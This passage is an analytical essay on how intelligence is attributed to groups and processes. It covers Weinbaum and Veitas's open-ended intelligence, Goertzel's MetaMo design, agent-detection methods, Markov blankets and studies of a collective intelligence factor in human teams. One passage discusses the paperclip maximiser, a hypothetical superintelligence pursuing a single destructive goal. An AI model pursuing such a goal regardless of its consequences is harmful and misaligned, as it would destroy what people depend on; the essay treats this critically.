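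Integration alone can't measure intelligence, because it is highest when every agent does the same thing. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore combine it with operational complexity (OC), which should reflect how many different things the group can do:

Int_t(P) = F(I_t(P), OC_t(P))

The subscript t marks the moment of measurement. To calculate OC, an investigator divides the population in two in every possible way, averages the mutual information between the parts for each size of the smaller part, and adds up the averages. For the sailors this gives the following results, in bits:

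| How the four sailors behave | Integration | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs, as above | 2.19 | 2.27 |
| All four always match | 3 | 2 |

The paper's text gives independent agents the highest operational complexity, but its formula gives them zero. The formula suits the theory better because it ranks highest the two pairs, which are coordinated without being identical. The pairs have more operational complexity than the four matching sailors but less integration, so we cannot tell which group shows more intelligence without the function F, which the paper never specifies.

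### Making sense before there is anyone to make it

The idea of operational closure comes from enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that treats cognition as something a living body does, rather than as building an inner picture of the world. Enactivists call this activity sense-making. A bacterium that lives on sugar swims towards it, and the sugar matters to the bacterium because it would die without food. Ezequiel Di Paolo and his colleagues, whom Weinbaum and Veitas quote, describe sense-making as evaluating what an interaction means for "the conservation of an identity". So on their account, sense-making requires that there already be an individual that maintains itself and could cease to exist.

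Weinbaum and Veitas hold that sense-making comes before any self-maintaining individual and allows one to form. Until then, they write, there is "still no one for whom sense is being made". They also deny that sense-making always serves to preserve something. For example, a scientist who abandons a theory for a better one loses an organised set of beliefs but understands more.

Weinbaum and Veitas are right that self-maintaining individuals must have come from something else, but an enactivist can accept this and still refuse to call the earlier process sense-making. Salt crystals also grow out of a disordered solution, and Veitas uses crystallisation as a metaphor for individuation, but nothing matters to the crystal. Enactivists can distinguish the bacterium from the crystal by asking whether there is an individual with something to lose. Weinbaum and Veitas see no merit in a sharp line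 between cognitive and other systems. They can say that the bacterium's organisation is more complex and open to change, but that is a difference of degree, and they have no working scale for it.

### Rivers, stars and evolution

Weinbaum and Veitas accept that rivers, stars, tools, buildings and even wars have some intelligence, though usually a limited amount. They are more interested in processes that are still open-ended, and say that evolution deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does. Evolution produced organisms, which are very good solutions to the problems of living in their environments.

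This doesn't show that evolution is intelligent, just as making fast cars doesn't make a factory fast. A better argument is that evolution has reached similar results by separate routes. For example, eyes that form images evolved independently in octopuses and vertebrates. But that argument works because biologists can say what an eye does and check whether it does it. Weinbaum and Veitas hold that in individuation the problem has no definite form at first, and that we can only infer it afterwards from the individual that solves it. We would need a description of the problem that doesn't depend on its solution. Otherwise any pebble solves the problem of forming exactly that pebble, and calling it a solution adds nothing to saying that it exists.

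They also write that open-ended intelligence "can never be spoken of clearly", and compare it to a baby learning to talk, who makes no clear sense at first but is still learning. The comparison supports a more optimistic view, because researchers can describe a baby's progress clearly by recording which sounds and words it uses at each age. An unclear beginning therefore doesn't prevent a clear theory of how something develops.

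The theory also offers no ranking. Weinbaum and Veitas say it isn't clear whether individuation can be measured in general, and they leave measurement, simulation and practical use as open problems. Veitas also criticises placing all minds on one line. He says this assumes that the world has a fixed structure, that intelligence is a tool for survival, and that environments don't change in response to the agents in them. These are fair criticisms of some rankings, but Legg and Hutter don't need the last two assumptions. Reward in their model doesn't have to be related to survival, and their environments respond to what the agent does.

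Weinbaum and Veitas say their concept "precedes and complements" the usual one, and that they don't radically depart from the idea of intelligence as a capacity to solve problems. This modest version is easy to accept, since Legg and Hutter would measure how well an agent does, and a theory of individuation would explain how an agent with those abilities and goals formed. But they also announce a "paradigm shift" and call only their own kind of intelligence truly general. That is a version of the bearer claim, with a process as the bearer. The argument from omissions supports only the modest version, because the fact that a process formed an agent doesn't show that the process has the agent's intelligence.

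### Goertzel's version

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, restates the idea in a form closer to ordinary definitions. On his reading, intelligence is a system's ability to both maintain itself as an individual and transform itself into something beyond what it is now, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources. The closest definition he knows is Pei Wang's, which is based on adaptation but doesn't mention fundamental transformation.

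Goertzel also sketches a more formal version of this idea. An observer identifies a chain of systems and regards each as a continuation of the one before. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes could be two links in the chain. The chain is more intelligent if it keeps going in a more complex environment and interacts with that environment in more complex ways. Two observers might disagree about whether a system has continued or something new has replaced it, and they would then assess different chains. Goertzel calls this only a rough attempt and says that open-ended intelligence by its nature eludes any particular formalisation.

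The two aims can conflict, since staying the same gets in the way of becoming something else. Goertzel therefore suggests reasoning about them with paraconsistent logic, in which a statement can be both true and false without every other statement following from it. "Future me is the same as past me" would be such a statement for anyone who is really developing. He proposes that an open-ended system have the goals of pursuing both aims itself and enabling all other systems to do so.

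This makes the theory easier to apply, but it also brings back much of what Weinbaum and Veitas removed, because it starts with a system that already has goals. They had also objected to enactivism for making the preservation of identity a basic value, and preserving identity is half of what Goertzel's systems seek.

Goertzel applies his version to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to cover the universe with paperclips. He says that no open-ended intelligence would pursue this goal, because success would destroy the system. He grants that such a machine may be possible, but would call it a "rogue physical process", like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence. Changing the label doesn't make the machine any less likely or less dangerous.

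In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a software framework for building AGI, Goertzel calls Weinbaum's account satisfying but "partly impressionistic" and not fully rigorous. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes MetaMo, a design that puts part of the account into mathematics. In MetaMo, an agent's motivational state consists of its goals and a set of modulators, such as how cautious it is. In each cycle, the agent appraises what the situation means for that state, then decides what to do. The agent also has two "overgoals" above its ordinary goals: individuation, which makes it more cautious and keeps its identity coherent, and transcendence, which makes it more exploratory.

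MetaMo also includes a contraction condition, which prevents a small disturbance from growing into a large change of behaviour within a few cycles. Individuation tightens this condition near safety boundaries, and transcendence loosens it elsewhere. The looser regions matter for open-endedness, because if every cycle shrank all differences by at least a fixed proportion and the situation never changed, the agent would settle into a single stable motivational state.

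### A trading network without a centre

Veitas tested a computer model based on the theory in his doctoral thesis. In his simulated economy, each agent offers one item and wants another, and the program looks for cycles of exchange. For example, Ann has a bicycle and wants a guitar, Bob has a guitar and wants a lamp, and Cara has a lamp and wants a bicycle. A centralised search examines the whole network at once. In a decentralised search, each agent looks through its contacts, their contacts and so on, up to a set distance. The decentralised search leaves links between similar items, which later searches can follow much as ants follow trails.

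In each simulation, Veitas planted a cycle and timed how long both methods took to find it. The centralised search was faster in almost all of the 1,554 simulations. On networks with random connections, the decentralised search often missed the cycle unless it reached very far.

Veitas objects that this comparison measures efficiency at reaching a known goal, while decentralised systems are for dealing with uncertainty. He compares them to evolution, which looks extremely wasteful if we count only the species alive today, since nearly all species that ever lived are extinct. He thinks a fair comparison would also need tasks that test how the methods deal with uncertainty, and doubts that anyone can design such tasks within the usual approach of testing hypotheses.

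He is right that a race to find a planted answer favours a method with access to all the information. But it seems possible to test how the methods handle uncertainty. An experimenter could remove some agents halfway through, or change what the others want, and count how many exchanges each method still found. If the decentralised search did well, that would be evidence for that way of searching. It would be evidence about open-ended intelligence only if the simulation also produced agents or goals that the programmer hadn't put there, but Veitas supplied both at the start.

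## Who decides where the system ends and what its goal is

To judge how intelligent a navigator or a crew is, an investigator must first specify which people and instruments belong to the system and what its goal is. Weinbaum and Veitas ask how boundaries and goals form. Researchers also disagree about whether an investigator discovers them or chooses them when describing the system.

### The intentional stance

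The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a system's behaviour. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and our knowledge of the system's materials. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and ask what such an agent would do. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle trace the currents in its circuits, but it is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win.

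In 2016, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, used this idea to fill a gap in a definition by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. McCarthy had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, but he hadn't said what it means to have a goal. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, Sutton's answer is that a system seeks a goal if we can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A resident can best understand a thermostat as trying to keep the house at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it needs to know how its parts work.

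On this view, whether a system has a goal depends partly on who is asking, but an observer can still be mistaken about it. A resident who thought the thermostat's goal was to keep the house at 30 degrees, when somebody had set it to 20, would keep making wrong predictions.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by how it responds to each input, and an agent by a goal that its actions mostly serve. An observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of description and then watches the system. The probability that it is an agent becomes

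P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent models taken together, and M_d is its probability under the device models taken together. If these are 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, the result is 0.75.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, the triangle reacted to whatever was in front of it and to its last move. In the agent models, it headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models made its path over 900 times as probable as the device models did. The agent models also fit its path better when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. The device models fit better when it ran in circles or simply turned at each wall.

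In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description won easily when the observer allowed for agents that change goals partway, but the device description would have won otherwise. The movements were the same either way, so the result depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered.

The observer's view of which descriptions are simple also matters. If a device can be any computer program, it can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count the time agent descriptions spend on planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the resulting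 probability that a system is an agent is subjective. They also assume that somebody has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs, so their method can help to decide whether a system has a goal, but not where the system ends.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that watching a system isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Alexander (2019) similarly proves in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that, when neither agents nor environments involve chance, any agent's reward in a single environment can be matched by another agent that takes the same sequence of actions but ignores everything it observes. An experimenter has to change the environment to tell the two apart.

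Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25 per cent of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it tries to go right and 30 per cent if it tries to go left. It counts as an agent if it would learn to go left when the experimenter usually put the cheese there.

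The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by changing the setup so that its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments correctly identify which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which agent each belongs to. One assumption is that agents always respond in the best way to changes they know about. The proof is good evidence that goals can be discovered, because two investigators who study the same variables and run the same experiments should reach the same answer.

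The investigators still have to choose the variables. If they leave out the cheese, they will identify the mouse's position as its goal. The number of agents they find can also depend on the model's level of detail. Some learning programs contain an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward those actions will bring. In a detailed model, the actor and critic are separate agents, with the actor following the critic's advice and the critic trying to make accurate predictions. In a coarser model, there is one agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

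### Systems that predict their own future

In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues look for a system's boundaries without first identifying its goals. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. Ideally, visitors to another planet could use such a definition to find individuals without knowing what kind of life to expect.

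An investigator measures many variables over time and divides them into a system, S, and an environment, E. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), an earlier version by the same researchers, defines two quantities for assessing the division:

Autonomy: A* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n)

Non-closure: nC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n | S_n)

Here I is mutual information and n is the time step. Autonomy measures how much the system's present state helps predict its next one. Non-closure measures how much the environment's state adds to that prediction. The investigator starts with a small system and adds variables. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the larger system probably captures more of the individual.

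Autonomy alone would be a poor guide to where a system ends, because Krakauer and colleagues show that it never falls as the system grows. An investigator could increase it by adding a clock from the house next door, simply because clocks are predictable. There are also many divisions to consider. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives their number as 2ⁿ − 2 for n variables, or 1,022 for ten variables.

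The definition allows organismal, colonial and environmentally driven forms of individuality, and one individual can contain others. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to groups of species in model ecosystems. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything else would make the prediction worse.

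### A thermostat in a room

Suppose a thermostat checks a room once a minute. If the room is cold, the heater will be on a minute later, and if the room is warm, the heater will be off. The room is warm whenever the heater was on a minute earlier, and cold otherwise. The weather has no effect. The heater and the room then repeat a four-minute cycle:

| Minute | Heater | Room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Cold |
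| 2 | On | Warm |
| 3 | Off | Warm |
| 4 | Off | Cold |

Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, regard a thermostat as a borderline case. An observer can describe it as a device that starts heating if the room is too cold, or as an agent whose goal is to keep the room near the set temperature. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so a small difference in the observer's assumptions could determine which one the observer chooses.

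Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

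To apply Krakauer and colleagues' test, we can represent the thermostat by its on-off switch. If the switch is on now, it is equally likely to be on or off a minute later, so its autonomy is zero. The room's temperature supplies the missing bit of information, so non-closure is 1 bit. The current state of the thermostat and room together predicts their next state perfectly, so their autonomy is 2 bits and their non-closure is zero. By this test, the system therefore includes both the thermostat and the room.

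If the investigator takes readings only every two minutes, the switch is always in the opposite position from the last reading. The thermostat alone then has an autonomy of 1 bit and a non-closure of zero, so there is no longer a reason to include the room.

| Test | Thermostat alone | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Borderline | Somebody must first specify it |
| Adaptation to changed effects | Not an agent | An agent, if it includes the design process |
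| Self-prediction every minute | Not an individual | An individual, if it includes the room |
| Self-prediction every two minutes | An individual | No reason to add the room |

Some of these verdicts differ because the tests are for different things. An individual in Krakauer and colleagues' sense doesn't need a goal, and the thermostat and its designers can together be an agent even if the thermostat alone isn't. The effect of the time between readings is a more serious problem, because the thermostat and the room are the same in both cases. Still, an investigator who takes readings every two minutes misses an effect of the room's temperature on the switch. If somebody cooled the room between readings, when it would otherwise have been warm, the next reading of the switch would be different. So some ways of measuring a system are better than others, even though the boundary can depend on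 which one an investigator uses.

### Markov blankets

Another way to look for boundaries uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Once we know the blanket's state, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. If x is the inside, y the outside and b the blanket, then

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

Suppose a ship's plotter learns about the coast only from the bearings the recorder reads out. If we know those bearings, we can learn nothing more about the coast from his pencil lines, so the bearings form a Markov blanket around him.

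The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use Markov blankets to say where a thing ends, as part of the free energy principle, a theory of how living things persist. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected that this confuses two uses of the idea. *The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to them, explains the two terms they use. A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a blanket in a scientist's statistical model, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between a thing and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a blanket's usefulness in a model doesn't show that the world has a boundary in the same place, just as lines of latitude on a chart don't show that there are lines on the sea.

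The reply argues that both are the same mathematical idea, applied to statistical inference in one case and to changing systems in the other. That may be true, but the same equation can describe a convenient division or a physical boundary, so we need other evidence to tell which one it describes. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) takes the more moderate position that there is a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries.

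Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) cites proofs that the probability of finding a blanket between a system's parts approaches 1 as the system gains variables, provided that blankets can leak a little. This counters the objection that many interesting systems have no blanket, but it makes blankets less useful for choosing a boundary. If the plotter, the bridge team and the ship all have blankets, an investigator needs another way to decide which of them is navigating.

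*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption that a Markov blanket must separate any two parts that don't affect each other directly. Suppose a messenger tells two people the same secret and then forgets it. The two affect each other only through him, but his present state no longer explains why they know the same thing. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many criticisms of blankets come from treating them as fixed, and proposes blankets that can move and change. That could help with a candle flame, whose material is always being replaced, though somebody still has to choose what to measure.

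### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system has agency without first adopting a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments. They adapt an account by Barandiaran and colleagues on which an agent has four properties, and they argue that each depends on such a commitment:

- **A boundary.** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. In a learning program, the agent could include a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two.
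- **Being the source of its actions.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall isn't the source of its own fall. But Abel and colleagues point out that tests such as Kenton and colleagues' depend on which variables the investigator includes.
- **A goal.** Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output. An observer needs a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out trivial goals.
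- **Adaptation.** A thermostat responds differently to heat and cold, so it adapts if any change in output counts. It always responds in the same way to the same temperature, so it doesn't adapt if only a change in its rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work. They make a good case that some choice is necessary, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. A model that leaves out the wrecking ball is worse at predicting when walls will fall. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain.

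In physics, a quantity can depend on the frame of reference and still be objective. A sailor walking towards the bow has one speed relative to the deck and another relative to the shore, but anyone who knows the ship's speed can convert one into the other. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a comparable rule for converting judgements about agency between frames.

### What this means for individuals and groups

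If agency depends on a frame, so does an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Alexander notes that a reward could stand for gold from a mine, dopamine in a brain or positive ratings on a website. Somebody therefore has to decide what the observations, actions and rewards are before an agent can be scored. An agent in this measure is just a policy, so the plotter with his hoey is a different agent from the plotter without it, and their scores may differ.

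This supports the relativity claim, though evaluators who agree on a frame can still compare agents, as they can when they agree on weights. Abel and colleagues also leave open whether intelligence requires agency. If it doesn't, a measure of intelligence could avoid some of these choices, though Legg and Hutter's would not.

People who attribute intelligence to groups face the same problem. A critic who calls the boundary around the plotter a choice can't assume that the boundary around the crew is a fact. Someone also has to decide whether the crew's goal is to determine the ship's position accurately, arrive safely or train novices, since a crew could be good at one and bad at another.

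When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a model of a human and a robot assistant with exactly the same goal, it identified the two as one agent. They regard this as an error, because they had built the model with two agents, and they say the case breaks one of their assumptions. Someone who believes in group agents might instead accept the result, but then whether a crew is one agent would depend on what its members want. If each sailor cared only about doing his own job well, the method might separate them, as it separates the actor and the critic.

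The example of the actor and the critic also suggests that both sides could be partly right. If a detailed model with two agents and a coarser model with one are both accurate, then the crew as a whole can navigate while its members are also agents with their own tasks. That would count against both the bearer claim, which denies that the intelligence belongs to the individual, and the view that only individuals can be intelligent.

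### What would show a boundary to be objective

A boundary has a strong claim to be objective if investigators still find it in the same place after changing how they describe the system. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) gives a definition of an individual in cellular automata that has some of this stability. Two exact copies of a pattern contain the same information, so their contents can't be used to tell them apart. But disturbing one copy needn't affect the other, and Doubrovinski counts them as separate individuals for this reason.

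Doubrovinski proves that the definition picks out the same individuals under any computable change of description that preserves which disturbances are possible and what they do. The definition also records the range of cut-offs for separateness over which two individuals remain distinct, so it doesn't rely on a single cut-off. Doubrovinski also proves that two systems can have identical histories but contain different individuals, so even a perfect record of what a system did may not be enough to find its boundaries. The investigator still has to decide which disturbances to consider. The proofs also concern simple artificial worlds, not crews.

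In a similar test on a ship, several investigators would each choose what to measure and how often, propose boundaries, and predict what would happen if somebody replaced the recorder, removed a chart or called out a false bearing. If they all arrived at the same boundary, and it predicted how far each disturbance would spread better than other boundaries did, we would have good reason to call it a fact about the ship. If the boundary moved whenever they changed the time between measurements, as it did with the thermostat, it would partly reflect their choices.

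Investigators could test what a system's goal is by separating outcomes that usually occur together. For example, an instructor could tell a novice in a navigation simulator that accurate position fixes would no longer earn points or praise. If the novice kept taking the same care, and changed his method whenever it stopped giving accurate positions, that would be evidence that he wanted accuracy for its own sake, whatever goal the instructor had assigned him.

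## Whether groups have a general ability of their own

If the investigators aboard the ship agreed that the crew and its instruments were the system that navigates, they still wouldn't know whether the crew's success came from anything beyond its members' own abilities, or whether a crew that navigates well would be good at other work. Psychologists have tested small groups of people for such a general ability since 2010. AI researchers have compared one language model with several, and have looked for something like a group inside a single model.

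### A common factor in group scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with factor analysis, which calculates how much of the variation in many scores a few underlying quantities could explain. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied this method to groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. If groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others, factor analysis yields a collective intelligence factor, c, on which each group gets a score. Woolley and colleagues regard c as a property of the group itself and not just of its members.

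In their first study, they randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three and measured each person's intelligence. In sessions of up to five hours, the groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and did a typing task. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The average correlation between scores on the five tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next for 18 per cent. A group's success at checkers had a correlation of 0.52 with its c score, 0.18 with its members' average intelligence and 0.13 with the intelligence of its most intelligent member. With so few groups, the last two correlations were not reliably different from zero.

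The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and the first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. This time the final task was to design a building under strict rules. When 63 people did it alone, their intelligence correlated at 0.33 with their results. For groups, the correlation with members' average intelligence was only 0.18, again not reliably different from zero. The groups' c still predicted success after Woolley and colleagues allowed for members' intelligence.

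They then looked for features of a group that went with a high c score:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here means a person's score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Women scored higher on it than men, which largely explains why groups with more women had higher c scores. The figure for speaking turns comes only from the groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was talking. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

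### The size of the factor

It is easy to read too much into the 43 per cent. If k tasks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first factor's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28 between them, the factor's share of the variation is 42 per cent, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues found. If the five tasks were unrelated, it would still be 20 per cent. A correlation of 0.28 also means that a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in another. When Woolley and colleagues excluded variation specific to single tasks, the factor's share was 31 per cent in the first study and 35 per cent in the second.

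This doesn't undermine the comparison with individuals, because the first factor in ordinary intelligence tests usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent by the same calculation. But it means we can't compare percentages from tests with different numbers of tasks. For example, Barlow and Dennis gave three tasks to 86 groups that worked online, and the first factor accounted for 42 per cent, but it would have accounted for 33 per cent even if the tasks were unrelated. The groups also ran an imaginary sweet factory. Success at this had correlations of only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15 with the other tasks, and Barlow and Dennis rejected the idea of a general factor. Barlow concludes in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that a group's performance depends more on the task and on how the members communicate than on their intelligence.

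Working online isn't enough to explain this result. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014), which Woolley co-wrote, reports a first factor that explained 49 per cent of the variance among groups that met in person and 41 per cent among groups that used only text chat. The choice of tasks is a likelier explanation. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, point out that nobody had shown that Barlow and Dennis's tasks reliably test ability.

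### Low effort

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence for a collective intelligence factor. They found that the factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also suspected that some of the correlation between task scores arose because some groups hardly tried, and some because each group's scores depend on the particular people in it.

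A few groups that hardly try can make scores on unrelated tasks correlate. Suppose five tasks have nothing in common, but a tenth of the groups make little effort and score two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) below the rest on all of them. Scores on any two tasks will then correlate at about 0.26, close to the figure in the first study, even though no group has any general ability.

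Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, reply that Crede and Howardson misread how strongly the factor relates to the tasks, and that the data don't support treating members' effort and abilities as statistical artefacts. Whether effort is an artefact depends partly on what c is used for. An officer who wants to predict how a crew will do next month may find a score that reflects laziness useful, because a lazy crew may well still be lazy then. But if c mostly measures effort, calling it intelligence is misleading.

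### Group scores and members' scores

In three studies published in 2017, Bates and Gupta gave five tests to 106 groups in Britain and India. They found a strong first factor but attributed it to the members' own ability. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups in these studies. In Woolley and colleagues' combined data, average intelligence had a correlation of 0.15 with c, which means it accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in c.

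Part of this gap may come from the choice of tests. Some of Bates and Gupta's tests were close to ordinary IQ tests, such as puzzles with missing letters or patterns to complete. A group can often solve such a puzzle by accepting the answer of whichever member sees it first, so members' intelligence should matter a lot. Planning a shopping trip together may depend more on how people divide the work. The two percentages may also not be directly comparable, since Bates and Gupta combined two of their studies in a more complex statistical model.

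Random assignment also reduces the correlation between members' intelligence and a group's results. If individual IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of about 9, because high and low scores partly cancel out. Groups differ less in average intelligence than individuals do in intelligence, so it can explain less of the difference in their results. This could account for most of the fall from 0.33 to 0.18 in the building task. If average intelligence mattered as much to a group of three as intelligence did to a person working alone, and other influences varied as much as before, the correlation would fall to about 0.20.

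Rowe, Hattie and Hester combined 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Of the 171 correlations between group tasks that they could examine, 163 were positive, so it is fairly well established that groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others. The cause is less clear. Every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the general factor, c, succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The correlation between members' average intelligence and c averaged 0.32 in the independent studies and 0.10 in those by Woolley and her collaborators.

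Rowe and colleagues also compared how well c and members' average intelligence predicted success at a later task. The correlation was 0.26 for c, based on 857 groups, and 0.06 for average intelligence, based on 366. But they also report that three earlier meta-analyses of group performance found a correlation of 0.28 with average intelligence, so c predicts group success about as well as members' intelligence did in that older research. They advise employers and schools to keep using individual tests until independent researchers have confirmed that c adds something.

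### The largest analysis and later tests

The largest body of evidence for c comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, with an average correlation of 0.27 between tasks. The best predictor of a group's score was how its members worked together, followed by the members' individual skill and then by the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that how members worked together was about twice as important as individual skill.

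If this ranking is right, it is the best evidence in this research for an ability that belongs to the group, since a way of working together isn't something any member has alone. But it ranks predictors, which may not be causes. Skilled people may find it easier to divide work sensibly, in which case a good process would be partly due to their skill. Rowe, Hattie and Munro add that Riedl and colleagues used only their own studies, all using one set of tests from MIT, and left out published studies that used other tests, even though most of those studies contradict their findings. Twenty-two studies with the same tests are good evidence that the result is repeatable, but weaker evidence that it would hold for firefighting or navigation.

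Later researchers have asked whether there is one group ability or several. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups, and two factors fitted the scores better than one. The factors resembled a standard division of individual intelligence into learned knowledge and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Individual and collective scores both predicted students' marks for group assignments, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.47. Twenty-nine groups are too few to settle how many factors there are. They also seem to be the same groups from Rowe's doctoral thesis that Rowe, Hattie and Hester had already included in their review.

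According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro, a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues supports a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. The review found several factors for tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflicting motives. A ship's crew does both kinds of task, so it could be reliably good at calculating positions and still be bad at settling a dispute over which harbour to head for.

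Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now also favour a more complicated structure. They analysed 22 studies with the same total numbers of people and groups as Riedl and colleagues' analysis, and found that a hierarchical model with three factors, collective memory, attention and reasoning, fit the data best. The model did especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. We would expect this if part of a group's ability develops in the group, though people also learn individually while they work together.

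### What a factor can show about the bearer

A common factor shows that something makes certain groups do better across tasks, but it doesn't identify what. If a group's score on every task were the average of what its members would have scored alone, groups with more able members would do better at everything. Factor analysis would then yield a strong c, even though working together added nothing. The same would happen if some groups had better equipment than others.

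Groups can also have an ability without any common factor. Suppose every crew can fix a ship's position near port, no sailor can do it alone, and all crews are equally good at it. Factor analysis would find no common factor, because it works only on differences between groups. Even if the critics are right that c is weak, Hutchins could still be right that a crew can do what its members can't.

The finding that c predicts success after researchers control for members' intelligence is more informative. But people also bring other abilities to a group, such as social sensitivity, and a sailor who reads his shipmates well can take that skill to his next ship. How members' abilities combine also matters. In *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, the score of the least socially sensitive member predicted a group's collective intelligence, but the average score did not. The lowest score is still a fact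 about a member, but an investigator who looked only at averages would miss it and might wrongly credit the group with an ability beyond those of its members.

*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that many people score near the top of the eyes test, so the test may not distinguish well between them. If researchers measure a personal skill badly, they can't fully control for it, and the part they miss will look like an ability of the group.

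Equal turn-taking is more plausibly a property of the group, because nobody can take turns alone. But we can't tell from the correlation whether equal turns help a group succeed. If only one member understands a puzzle, the others' lack of understanding may cause both the unequal conversation and the group's poor result. An experimenter could test whether equal turns help by making some groups share the conversation equally and leaving others alone.

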